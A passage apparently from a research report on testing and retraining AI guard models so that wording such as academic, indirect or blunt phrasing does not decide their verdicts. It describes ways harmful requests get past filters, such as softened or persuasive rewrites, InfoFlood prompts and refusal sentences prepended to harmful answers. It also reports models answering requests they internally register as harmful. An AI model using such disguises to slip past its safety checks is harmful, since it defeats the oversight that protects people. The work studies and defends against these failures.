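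A study should publish the rate of harmful answers for each wording as well as the difference in percentage points, because the difference alone doesn't show the relative increase. JailbreakBench's judge, which showed the largest difference, rated 62.4% of answers to the framed requests harmful, compared with 42.3% for the plain questions. Granite Guardian, which showed the smallest, rated 11.4% and 3.6% harmful. Yet the relative increase was larger with Granite Guardian, where the rate roughly tripled, than with JailbreakBench's judge, where it rose by about half.

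A sixth judge, StrongREJECT's grader, reversed the result, scoring the plain questions 33.7 points higher on the eight models it covered. It grades whether the answer serves the request it is shown, and many of the plain questions were analytical, so a model could answer them helpfully without doing harm. When Gu and colleagues regraded a sample against a version of each question that asked for practical help, the gap shrank from 34 points to 10. The wording shown to the judge can therefore affect the score more than the wording being tested.

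Requiring at least two judges to call an answer harmful makes the result more stable. When Gu and colleagues ran the experiment twice, the measured effect changed by 6.4 points between runs if JailbreakBench's judge decided alone, but by no more than about 2 points if at least two judges had to agree.

The tester also needs human labels, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. Gao reports that people considered about 45% of the answers harmful. A classifier trained for the task would have put the figure at 53%, and three small general-purpose chat models would have put it at 36%, 8% and 3%. Larger models with better instructions might do well, but a tester can't assume that they will.

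A judge can also create a difference between two wordings when none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true rate of harmful answers, α, and the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. Suppose half the answers to both plain and academic requests are harmful, and the judge labels 80% of each set correctly. If its TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on answers to plain requests, it labels 46% of them harmful. If they are 0.90 and 0.30 on answers to academic requests, it labels 60% harmful, and the 14-point difference is due entirely to the judge's errors.

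This could easily happen with academic wording, because academic requests tend to get academic answers. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, cite earlier evidence that judges give stylistic features such as politeness and formatting more weight than correctness or safety. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers to *each* wording and estimate TPR and FPR separately. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected rate:

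α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 both give 50%, so the false effect disappears. The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, as they are for a judge that is hardly better than guessing.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also create a difference. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies vary widely. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. An earlier study that tried the same requests once each had reported 31%.

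### Adding academic wording

To test academic register, the tester adds an academic version of each request that states its aim as directly as the plain version does. Judges should score separately how academic each version sounds and how directly it states its aim. Otherwise the academic version may also be vaguer, and the test will repeat Karne's result but attribute it to academic register.

The test should also control for length and information. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the framed requests averaged 786 characters and the plain ones 81, and the framed ones contained details that the plain ones lacked. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the extra information. Adding a second plain version, as long and as detailed as the academic one, would solve this. Comparing the two plain versions would measure the effect of length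 and detail, and comparing the long plain version with the academic one would measure the effect of register.

A test could start with SORRY-Bench's requests in technical terms. Mishra and colleagues included these in their test but grouped them with slang, dialect and misspellings, so their results don't give a separate figure for technical language.

The harmless requests should be reworded in the same way and assessed by the same judges. The cook's and the chemist's questions about stale bread are one possible pair, though questions from the same fields as the harmful requests are more informative. Mishra and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises, then added the share of harmful requests that a monitor let through to the share of harmless ones that it flagged. A coin flip would have a combined error rate of 1.0. The published Latent Guard scored between 0.78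 and 0.96, depending on the model, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

The table uses three invented filters to show how to read the results. Each cell gives the share of requests flagged in plain wording, then in academic wording, at one fixed threshold.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 90% → 60% | 5% → 1% | Academic wording lowers every score. |
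| Filter B | 90% → 60% | 5% → 5% | Academic wording hides signs of harm. |
| Filter C | 90% → 92% | 5% → 25% | Academic wording raises suspicion. |

A test using only harmful requests would give filters A and B the same result and rate C the best. Lowering the threshold for academic text might restore much of A's recall, because its false positive rate is low enough to allow some increase. The same change would give B more false positives. These harmless pairs show whether wording affects a filter's decisions, but measuring how much false positives affect working scientists requires prompts written by those scientists.

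The analysis should compare decisions within each pair, not two overall percentages. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose a filter treats 160 of 200 pairs alike, flags only the plain version in 30 and flags only the academic version in 10. If wording made no difference, the 40 changed pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. Several versions of one request, or several samples of one answer, are not independent evidence, so Karne calculated margins of error by resampling whole requests.

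The same method works for an output filter, but with reworded answers instead of requests. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased models' answers and looked for a "label flip", where a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the filter's verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse. A developer that screens both requests and answers needs both tests, because an academic request can get past the input filter and lead to an academic answer that gets past the output filter.

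## How to find out what a filter reacts to

A paired-wording test can show that a filter misses the academic version of a request but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, new training data can correct a bad association but may do little for a filter that is too small to follow complicated text.

### Four explanations for a miss

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
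| The filter learned from its training data that blunt wording means harm. | Softer wording lowers the scores of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. | Reword harmless requests in the same way and compare their scores. |
| Complicated text overwhelms the filter. | The filter misses a harmful aim in complicated text even when the text states the aim bluntly. | Compare blunt and indirect statements of one aim in equally complicated text. |
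| Cited authority makes the request look legitimate. | A credible source lowers the score even when the rest of the request stays plain. | Add and remove sources, with an irrelevant source of the same length as a control. |
| The rewording changed the request. | The model's answers don't serve the original aim. | Have people compare the versions, and grade the answers against the original request. |

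The first test should be whether the versions ask for the same thing, because the other results mean little if they don't. According to the grading in Karne's experiment, a change of meaning could explain only a minority of cases.

The first explanation describes a *shortcut*, a surface feature that a classifier has learned to use instead of the property it should detect. Public collections of harmful requests make this shortcut easy to learn. Of the 647 benchmark requests that Karne used, 335 were blunt in their original form, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. Similar training data would give a filter few examples of harmful requests that don't state their aim.

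Yadav and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call "information overload". Their own results count against it for the model that answers the request. They counted only full answers as successes, and a model can hardly answer a request fully without understanding it. The success rate also fell for the longest requests, where overload should be greatest. But a small guard model might still lose track of text that a larger model follows. If the guard can answer questions, the tester can check this by asking it to choose the plain summary that matches a complicated request. If it chooses correctly but still lets the request through, the cause is not a failure to understand the request.

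Some evidence supports the explanation based on authority. Ge and colleagues found that author names and publication venues made GPT-4o easier to persuade. Karne ran Qwen3Guard on SORRY-Bench requests reworded in five persuasive styles, including appeals to experts and to evidence. The guard flagged 8% of them, compared with an average of 44% across 24 collections of harmful requests. But persuasive rewrites may also be longer and less direct, so the low figure doesn't show that authority caused the misses. If the control with an irrelevant source also lowers the score, the filter is reacting to the format of a citation, which is another shortcut.

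### How to read harm from a model's activations

With an open model, a tester can also look for the cause in the activations. A language model processes text in layers, and its activations are the long list of numbers it produces for each token after each layer. A *direction* is a pattern of change in those numbers. The tester can find a direction for harm and use it to score requests in five steps.

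1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts. Karne used 100 of each.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at the last token of the user's request. The position matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at this token group requests by whether they are harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they group requests by whether the model will refuse.
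3. Average the activations for each group and subtract: *d* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).
4. For a new request with activations *h*, calculate how far *h* extends along *d*: reading = (*h* · *d*) ÷ |*d*|.
5. Compare the reading with those for ordinary harmless prompts. Karne measured readings in standard deviations (SD) of the readings for 10,000 WildChat prompts, and only 1% of these prompts scored above +2.1.

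The result depends on the quality of the examples. If the harmful examples are blunter than the harmless ones, the "harm" direction also picks up bluntness. Suppose a model had two numbers per request, one for danger and one for bluntness. If the harmful examples average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (0, 0), then *d* is (4, 3) and its length is 5. A dangerous, blunt request at (4, 3) gets a reading of 25 ÷ 5 = 5. The same request in soft wording, at (4, 0), gets 3.2, although the danger hasn't changed. A harmless but blunt request at (0, 3) gets 1.8 instead of 0.

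Mohammad and Bayazıt point out in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) that a plain difference of averages ignores how much prompts with the same label vary in length, wording and style. They use linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to features that vary widely within each group. This raised a combined score of precision and recall by 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 100. If nearly all the harmful examples are blunt, the method can't remove that shortcut, because bluntness varies little within the harmful group and still separates it from the harmless one.

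### What happened inside the model and the guard

Karne took these readings in Gemma for all three levels of explicitness. The most informative comparison covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. Their harm readings fell by an average of 3.8 SD between the blunt version and the softest version that Gemma answered. The indirect requests that Gemma answered averaged +1.2 SD, well below the +2.1 cut-off, while those it refused averaged +3.1.

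The harm readings of the 344 requests also fell inside Qwen3Guard, by 2.1 standard deviations. But the direction accounts for only part of the guard's decision. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the reading alone caught 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while the guard's verdict caught 26%.

Harm scores fall along with explicitness in these readings, but that doesn't prove that wording drives the guard's verdict. To test this, Karne used *steering*, which changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. For half of the requests, Karne averaged the change in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one to get an explicitness direction. Karne then took the indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered and added this change to their activations at eight layers. A push of 1 equals the average change from indirect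 to blunt wording.

| Size of push | Explicitness direction | Same, with harm direction removed | Explicitness learned from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Each cell gives the share of requests the guard flagged. The random pushes were as large as the others and had almost no effect, so disturbing the guard does not by itself make it flag more. The second column of results comes from a version of the direction without its harm component. This version left the guard's harm reading almost unchanged but kept about half the effect at pushes of 0.2 and 0.5.

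The best evidence that the guard uses a shortcut comes from the direction learned from harmless text. Karne built it from 450 harmless WildChat prompts, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. A full push along this direction raised the flag rate to 96% and the guard's internal measure of harm by 3.8 SD, slightly more than the 3.3 SD from the direction learned on harmful requests. This measure therefore responds strongly to a change in wording that involves no harm.

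Karne found a smaller result consistent with this. The guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 harmless prompts as their users had written them and 0.6% of the same prompts in indirect wording. Complexity explains the evidence less well, because Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct versions and 94% of the blunt ones, even though the direct versions were shorter.

Karne describes the steering result as consistent with a shortcut, not as proof of one. It comes from one guard and one kind of intervention, and removing a single harm direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations. Because Karne steered only harmful requests, the result also doesn't show whether bluntness alone would make the guard flag a harmless one. The levels also differ in more than style. A blunt version could state that an act was illegal or name its victim, while an indirect version could offer an innocent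 pretext. A stated intention is relevant evidence, even if the guard relies on it too much.

This doesn't show how guards treat academic language, but the same method could easily be used to test it. A tester could rewrite harmless requests in academic language, calculate the average change in the guard's internal representation, and add that change to its representations of plainly worded harmful requests. If the guard then flagged fewer of them, and a random change of the same size had no effect, academic wording alone would be enough to cause misses.

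### Whether the model registers the harm and answers anyway

A harmful request can get through because the model doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues showed that the second can happen in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Harmful requests that the models accepted still had activations close to those of harmful requests they refused, when measured at the last token of the request. Some jailbreaks greatly weakened the signal for refusal but left the signal for harm strong.

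They confirmed the difference by steering the model. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though it made the model refuse harmless instructions in ordinary use. If harm and refusal shared a single direction, steering along it couldn't have produced opposite answers.

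The two readings help distinguish the explanations. If cited authority works by making a harmful request seem justified, the harm reading could stay high while the refusal reading falls. If the model has learned a shortcut or can't follow the text, or if the request is milder, the harm reading should fall too. In Karne's 344 requests, both readings fell. *HARC* (2026) also reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model begins to answer.

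The studies disagree more about how well the harm signal works as a filter. Zhao and colleagues turned it into Latent Guard, which on Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Karne's version caught only 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The studies used different models and prompts, and Karne allowed only 1% false positives. But even at 10%, the harm reading still missed half of those requests. The signal may therefore work against some kinds of disguise and not others, so a developer has to test it on the kind they need to catch.

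Yadav and colleagues also looked inside a model, but their measurement is harder to interpret. They compared the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 safe, 50 plainly harmful and 50 InfoFlood requests. The cosine distance between the average activations, which is 0 when they point the same way, was 0.10 for safe and InfoFlood requests, 0.48 for safe and plainly harmful ones, and 0.46 for InfoFlood and plainly harmful ones. By this measure, the InfoFlood requests were much closer to the safe requests than to the harmful ones they were rewritten from.

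Yadav and colleagues take this as support for information overload, but a shortcut or a change of meaning would produce the same pattern. The distances reflect every difference between the groups, including length and tone, not just harm. Adding harmless requests rewritten in the InfoFlood style would show how much of the movement comes from style alone.

### Verdicts that change under paraphrase

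Output filters also react to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* tested six guard models on ordinary paraphrases of answers and counted how many answers had at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict. Depending on the guard, the verdict changed to safe for 36% to 75% of the answers first rated confidently unsafe, and to unsafe for less than 1% of those first rated confidently safe. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the unsafe groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

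More unusual styles also caused errors in the other direction, sometimes making harmless answers look unsafe. The study tested legal language, the closest of its styles to academic register, along with Shakespearean, melodramatic and pirate speech. For 6% to 49% of answers, at least one paraphrase in these styles changed a confidently safe verdict to an unsafe one. These figures combine all four styles, so they don't show how much legal language contributed.

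Some flips happened because the paraphrase changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to check that paraphrases kept the original meaning. In a separate test against human ratings of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted fewer than 7% of the pairs that did match. One accepted paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in, so the rise in Llama Guard 3's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90 is at least partly reasonable.

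Changes in meaning can't explain every flip. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, though both are harmless refusals. The guard may have been reacting to the word "unsafe" rather than the sentence's meaning.

### Guards that barely reacted to rewording

The strongest evidence against a general weakness to wording comes from guards that check each action an AI agent plans, such as sending an email or making a payment, before the agent carries it out. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 of these guards on 1,220 actions with known labels. They reworded only the user's instruction and left the action, the agent's earlier steps and the label unchanged. Four of the six English rewordings changed the style: one used different vocabulary,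 and the others were terse, casual, or polite and verbose. Of the other two, one added typing errors and one was a paraphrase written by a person. As a control, the researchers changed only the spaces in the text.

Averaged over the six rewordings, general-purpose models used as guards changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than in the control. For four guards built specifically for agents, the difference ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points. With the polite and verbose style, which is the closest to academic prose, the difference was at most 3.0 points for any guard. The effect of this style on false positives was inconsistent, as it lowered one small model's rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. Only one guard lost a significant amount of recall under any rewording, and it lost 1.3 points.

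For the four specialised guards, translating the instruction into languages such as German, Turkish and Amharic changed 2.9% to 7.7% more verdicts than the control did, about twice the excess from rewording it in English. The changes were concentrated in a few instructions, so a tester should look at the results for each request as well as the average. For example, one Turkish translation raised the share of actions a guard blocked for that instruction from 12% to 92%.

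This careful study had a human paraphrase, a control for noise and nearly half a million verdicts. Its main limitation is that all the actions came from 58 instructions. It is good evidence that guards don't inevitably react to wording. Three differences might explain why Karne's guards did.

The difference in task is the most likely explanation. The text guards in Karne's study had only the request as evidence, while the guards in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study could also see the proposed action and everything the agent had done. The benchmark's attacks in the latter study are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, such as emails and web pages, so rewording an innocent user's instruction doesn't hide them. When the researchers removed the user's instruction entirely, the best guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons.

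The type of guard probably matters too. Most of the agent guards were general-purpose models following written instructions, and the specialised ones changed their verdicts more. In Karne's study, gpt-oss-safeguard, which follows a written policy, reacted least to explicitness. But its flag rate still changed by 17 points, while the most sensitive agent guard's changed by only a few, so the type of guard can't explain the whole difference.

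The strength of the rewording is harder to judge. Demirkiran and Ernstberger required every version to keep names, dates and amounts and to add no urgency or permission. Karne required each level to differ clearly in how openly it stated a harmful aim. For nearly all the agent guards, heavy edits changed no more verdicts than light ones, so the amount of editing seems unimportant. How openly an instruction states a harmful aim could still matter, but the agent study didn't vary that.

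One experiment could test whether the effect comes from the task, the guard or the rewording. Researchers would give the same guards mild and strong rewordings of harmful requests, first alone and then with the agent's proposed action. If the effect disappeared once the guards could see the action, the task would be the explanation. If it varied mainly from guard to guard, or between mild and strong rewordings, the explanation would be the guard or the rewording.

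### Varying several features at once

A test can show that academic wording has a clear effect without showing which feature of the wording caused it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, faced a similar problem with harmful requests to AI agents. Each request gave the agent a web address, and they measured how often the agent fetched the page. They divided each of 147 requests into a topic, a requested operation (what the user wants done) and a detail about how specific the answer should be. They then used a *factorial* design, making eight versions of each request to cover every combination of keeping these parts or replacing them with neutral wording.

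The effect of a part is the average difference between versions with and without it. For the operation, with *ρ* as the share of requests for which the agent fetched the page:

effect = ¼ × the sum, over the four combinations of the other two parts, of (*ρ* without the operation − *ρ* with it)

Across seven open models, neutralising the operation made agents fetch the page 19 percentage points more often on average, compared with 8 points for neutralising the topic and 7 for the specific detail. The effect of neutralising the operation ranged from −6 points in Mistral 7B to 40 in Llama 3.2 3B. Three commercial models also reacted most to the operation.

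Another control kept the dangerous topic but gave the user a protective or educational goal. Six of the seven models then fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time. The topic alone rarely stopped these six models from fetching the page, which is encouraging for researchers who work on such topics.

Nawal and colleagues caution that their edits changed meaning, vocabulary and sometimes naturalness at the same time. The 19 points could therefore reflect the operation's meaning or just the words used to express it. They recommend using human-written pairs that differ in only one respect.

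A steering result needs to be tested on new requests. In one experiment, removing a direction for the requested operation raised page fetches by 13 to 51 points in five models when they were tested on the same requests used to find the direction. On new requests, removing it raised page fetches by at most 9.5 points more than removing a random direction did, and the rise was clear in only four models.

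A tester could diagnose a filter with the same design, using technical vocabulary, citations and a formal problem statement as the three parts. The request and the text length would stay the same in all eight versions. Testing every combination matters because features can reinforce each other. Suppose a filter flags 90% of plain harmful requests, 85% with technical vocabulary, 88% with citations and 60% with both. Testing one feature at a time would suggest that the two together lower the detection rate by 5 + 2 = 7 points, but they lower it by 30. The extra 23 points are an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when the features occur together.

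## How to train a filter so that wording does not decide

A filter can learn to judge requests by their style when one style of wording, such as bluntness, appears mostly under one label in its training data. The remedy is to include every style among both the harmful and the harmless examples, so that style no longer predicts the label.

Guards have also learned shortcuts from one-sided data about styles other than bluntness, such as the wording of refusals. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training data. Its answers to harmful prompts include 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". The researchers then added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of 282 harmful answers and left the rest of each answer unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless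 for 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model, describes the opposite mistake. Its developers at first translated only harmful prompts into other languages. The guard then treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers corrected this by translating harmless prompts as well.

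### What happened when Karne retrained a guard

Karne tested the remedy on explicitness by retraining Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of data. The training set had 450 of the 647 requests and the test set had the other 197, with all three wordings of each request in the same set. Karne trained the guard on each mixture three times, with different random seeds, and reset the threshold after each run so that the guard flagged 1% of WildChat prompts.

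The table shows averages. The first results column covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The "Alarming words" column covers XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain words such as "kill" in an innocent sense. The last column covers 24 collections of harmful requests not used in training.

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives: indirect wording | False positives: alarming words | Recall on unseen collections |
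|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful rewrites | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus over-refusal examples | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites, plus harmless rewrites with alarming words and a distillation term | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

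The first retraining used the 450 harmful requests in their original benchmark wording, along with 1,350 ordinary WildChat prompts. Recall rose from 24% to 42%, so the extra examples of harm helped, but the guard still missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

Karne then replaced each harmful request with its indirect, direct and blunt versions and kept the same harmless prompts. The underlying requests hadn't changed, so the further rise to 98% came from the variety of wording. But the guard now flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts when they were worded indirectly, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts as users had written them. All the indirect rewrites in its training data were labeled harmful, so it had learned to treat the style as a sign of harm.

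Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same three ways brought that figure down to 1.1%. Recall on answered indirect requests fell from 98% to 89%, probably because some of the earlier detections came from flagging indirect wording in general. Changing the threshold could not have achieved the same result, since the original guard caught only 68% of these requests even at a false positive rate of 10%.

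The results were similar for Llama Guard 3. Training on harmful rewrites alone raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless rewrites to the training data reduced that rate to 1.3%, with recall at 91%.

Claude wrote most of the softer versions, so the guards may have partly learned its habits. The unseen collections test this. Training with rewrites on both sides raised Qwen3Guard's recall on requests in persuasive styles from 8% to 36%, so it had learned something that applied beyond Claude's rewrites, though it still missed most of these requests.

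### Why ordinary over-refusal examples backfired

Karne retrained several guards on harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts. Every one became more likely to flag prompts containing alarming words, because those words appeared mostly in the harmful examples. An obvious fix is to add *hard negatives*, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

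Adding the hard negatives to the rewrites reduced false positives on alarming words by only about one percentage point and cut recall on persuasive requests from 36% to 4%. Adding them to the harmful requests in their original wording hurt recall even more. It fell from 42% to 4% on answered indirect requests, and the guard caught none of the persuasive ones.

Karne attributes this to the style of the OR-Bench prompts, which are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labeled "safe". According to this explanation, the guard learned to treat that style as safe whether or not the request was harmful, and many jailbreaks are written in much the same way. The results fit this explanation, but a direct test would also include harmful requests in the style of OR-Bench.

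A developer could easily have missed the failure because it appeared only in the unseen collections. On Karne's own test requests, recall with both the rewrites and the hard negatives was 91%, slightly higher than without the hard negatives.

### Matched harmless examples and the distillation term

Karne had more success with 450 harmless requests that contained alarming words, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. This gave the filter harmless examples of those words at every level of explicitness. Adding these requests to the rewrites on both sides lowered false positives on alarming words from 9.4% to 6.8%. Using 1,500 such requests brought no further benefit.

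These examples could not replace ordinary harmless text. When they were the only harmless examples, the guard gave near-maximum scores to 7–11% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% then required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall on answered indirect requests fell to 40%.

The final version added a *distillation term*, a penalty for moving away from the original guard's judgement on harmless text. For each harmless training example,

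penalty = Σ *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *t*)

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts, *s* is the probability the new guard gives a verdict, and *t* is the probability the original guard gave it. Suppose there are two verdicts and the original guard gave a harmless request a 2% probability of being unsafe. If the new guard gives it 3%, the penalty is about 0.002. If it gives 30%, the penalty is about 0.58. Harmful examples carry no penalty, so their scores can still rise freely.

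With this term, false positives on alarming words fell from 6.8% to 4.8%. XSTest has only 250 prompts and the margins of error overlap, so the term's contribution is uncertain. Together, the matched examples and the term lowered recall on persuasive requests from 36% to 23%. On Llama Guard 3, the same two changes cut these false positives from 30% to 13% and slightly raised recall on the unseen collections, so the loss of recall depends on the guard.

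The penalty term preserves the original guard's scores on harmless text, including its mistakes, which could be a problem for a developer who wants to stop a filter from blocking scientists. It would make sense to leave out of the penalty any harmless examples that the original guard wrongly flagged.

### Training for the same verdict on every paraphrase

Labelled rewrites take work to produce and check. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos tried training a guard without safety labels to give similar scores to texts with the same meaning. They applied this method to models' answers in five steps.

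1. A language model paraphrases an answer, then discards any paraphrase that it judges to have changed the meaning.
2. The guard gives each remaining version a score *p* between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe).
3. The method picks one target score for the whole set. It converts the scores to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and checks whether they are skewed. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th. Otherwise it is about the 40th, slightly on the cautious side.
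4. Training adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target.
5. The process repeats over the whole collection, four times in this study.

Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The two high scores skew the set upwards, so the training target is the 25th percentile, 0.12, rather than the mean, 0.37. Training then pulls those two lenient scores down towards the others. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean or the median as the target, accuracy fell slightly on average, and some guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe.

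With the skew-based target, verdicts became more stable in all six guards. The average rate at which a paraphrase reversed the verdict fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard 3, and from 35% to 7% for Google's smaller ShieldGemma. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers labeled for safety by people, rose by one to three percentage points in five of the guards and barely changed in the sixth.

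Stable verdicts can still be wrong. Reversals fell sharply in the smaller ShieldGemma, but its accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%. In styles that the guards hadn't seen in training, including legal language, confidently unsafe verdicts became more stable in all six guards, but confidently safe verdicts became less stable in three. For the larger Granite Guardian, an IBM model, the share of safe verdicts that at least one paraphrase flipped to unsafe rose from 19% to 27%. More harmless text in an unfamiliar style could therefore be blocked.

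The lack of labels is also the method's main weakness against disguised requests. Suppose five versions of a harmful text score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10, so the guard catches only the last two. The method treats these low scores as outliers and sets the target at 0.93. Training would then raise the two correct scores and make the guard miss all five versions. Academic paraphrases could easily produce scores like these if academic wording makes the guard miss harm.

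Karne's method avoids this problem because the label stays the same however many versions the guard gets wrong, but someone has to supply correct labels and check that every version asks for the same thing. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, for guards that depend on keywords, reducing reliance on shortcuts was not enough, and that training must also encourage use of the intended features. A developer could combine the two methods by training on labelled rewrites and adding a penalty when versions of one request get different scores, but neither study tested this.

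### Applying the principle to academic wording

Karne's experiment varied explicitness, so applying its lesson to academic wording is an inference. If the lesson holds, a filter needs training examples of both harmful and harmless requests in each style, plain and academic.

Adding only the combination that is causing trouble would encourage the filter to judge requests by their wording. If developers add only the disguised requests that got past the filter, it would be encouraged to treat scholarly wording as a sign of harm. Adding only the questions that scientists complain were blocked would encourage it to treat scholarly wording as a sign of safety, which is the mistake that the OR-Bench examples caused.

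A few examples that go against the usual link between style and label may not be enough. Feng and colleagues also examined GR-Train, a collection in which 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". Two guards trained on it still changed their verdicts on 16% and 22% of harmful answers when a refusal sentence was placed before the answer, compared with 5–6% for neutral sentences. A reasonable target is to have the same share of harmful examples among academic texts as among plain texts within each subject. If 90% of the academic texts in a subject were harmless, the filter could label 90% of them correctly from style alone.

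The harmless scholarly examples should include:

- **Questions close to the harmful ones.** *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a harmless counterpart for every narrow category of harm, on the same topic and with much of the same vocabulary. For chemical weapons, the harmless side includes questions about treaties, laboratory safety and decontamination.
- **Ordinary scholarship.** The food chemist's question about stale bread belongs here. Without such text, a filter could end up like Karne's guard that saw only harmless requests with alarming words.
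- **Each academic feature, alone and in combination.** Technical vocabulary, citations and formal problem statements should all appear on both sides, in texts of similar length.
- **Plain versions of the same questions.** Otherwise, the subject of a question could be confused with its style.

Research framings need the same balance. If historical or scientific purposes appeared only in harmless examples, a false claim of such a purpose could make a harmful request look safe. For this reason, HaloGuard's training data includes educational and research pretexts in both harmful and harmless examples. The smaller HaloGuard model outperformed all the open guards it was compared with on average, including much larger ones, but that result reflects the whole design and doesn't show how much the balance contributed.

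Domain experts should write or check the examples. Only a specialist can reliably tell whether the academic version of a request means the same as the plain one, and whether answering a routine-looking question would give dangerous help. Wrong labels train the filter to draw the boundary in the wrong place. Experts also know what their colleagues ask, including terse and badly worded questions. Text from language models tends to be cleaner and more uniform, so if experts write only harmless examples, the filter could learn to tell human from machine writing instead of harmless from harmful requests. Experts should therefore write some of the harmful examples too.

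References also need checking, since a search-based check found errors in about 3% of the references in HaloGuard's harmless examples. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company when it rewrote the rules it uses to generate training data for its biology classifier.

### Testing on new topics and styles

The test set should contain topics that are absent from the training data. If the harmful version of a request is in the training data and its harmless counterpart is in the test set, the filter may do well because it recognises the topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore keeps a request, its counterpart and all their rewordings and translations in the same part of the data.

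Developers should also hold out whole styles from training. A developer could train on technical vocabulary and citations, test on formal problem statements, and then rotate the three. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) did not test guards, but it used this approach to test a method for separating meaning from style in models' internal states. The method still worked on styles left out of training, but less well on casual and technical ones. On simplified and verbose text, it kept only about 60–69% of its ability to separate meaning from style. Academic requests are often both technical and verbose, so good results on familiar styles may not carry over to them.

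The final filter can train on every style, but it still needs a test on text from other sources, preferably written by people. Karne's unseen collections include SORRY-Bench's requests in technical terms. The results for those requests would be the closest evidence about academic wording, but the averages in the retraining comparison don't show them separately.

After each round of retraining, five signs suggest that the filter has learned a new shortcut:

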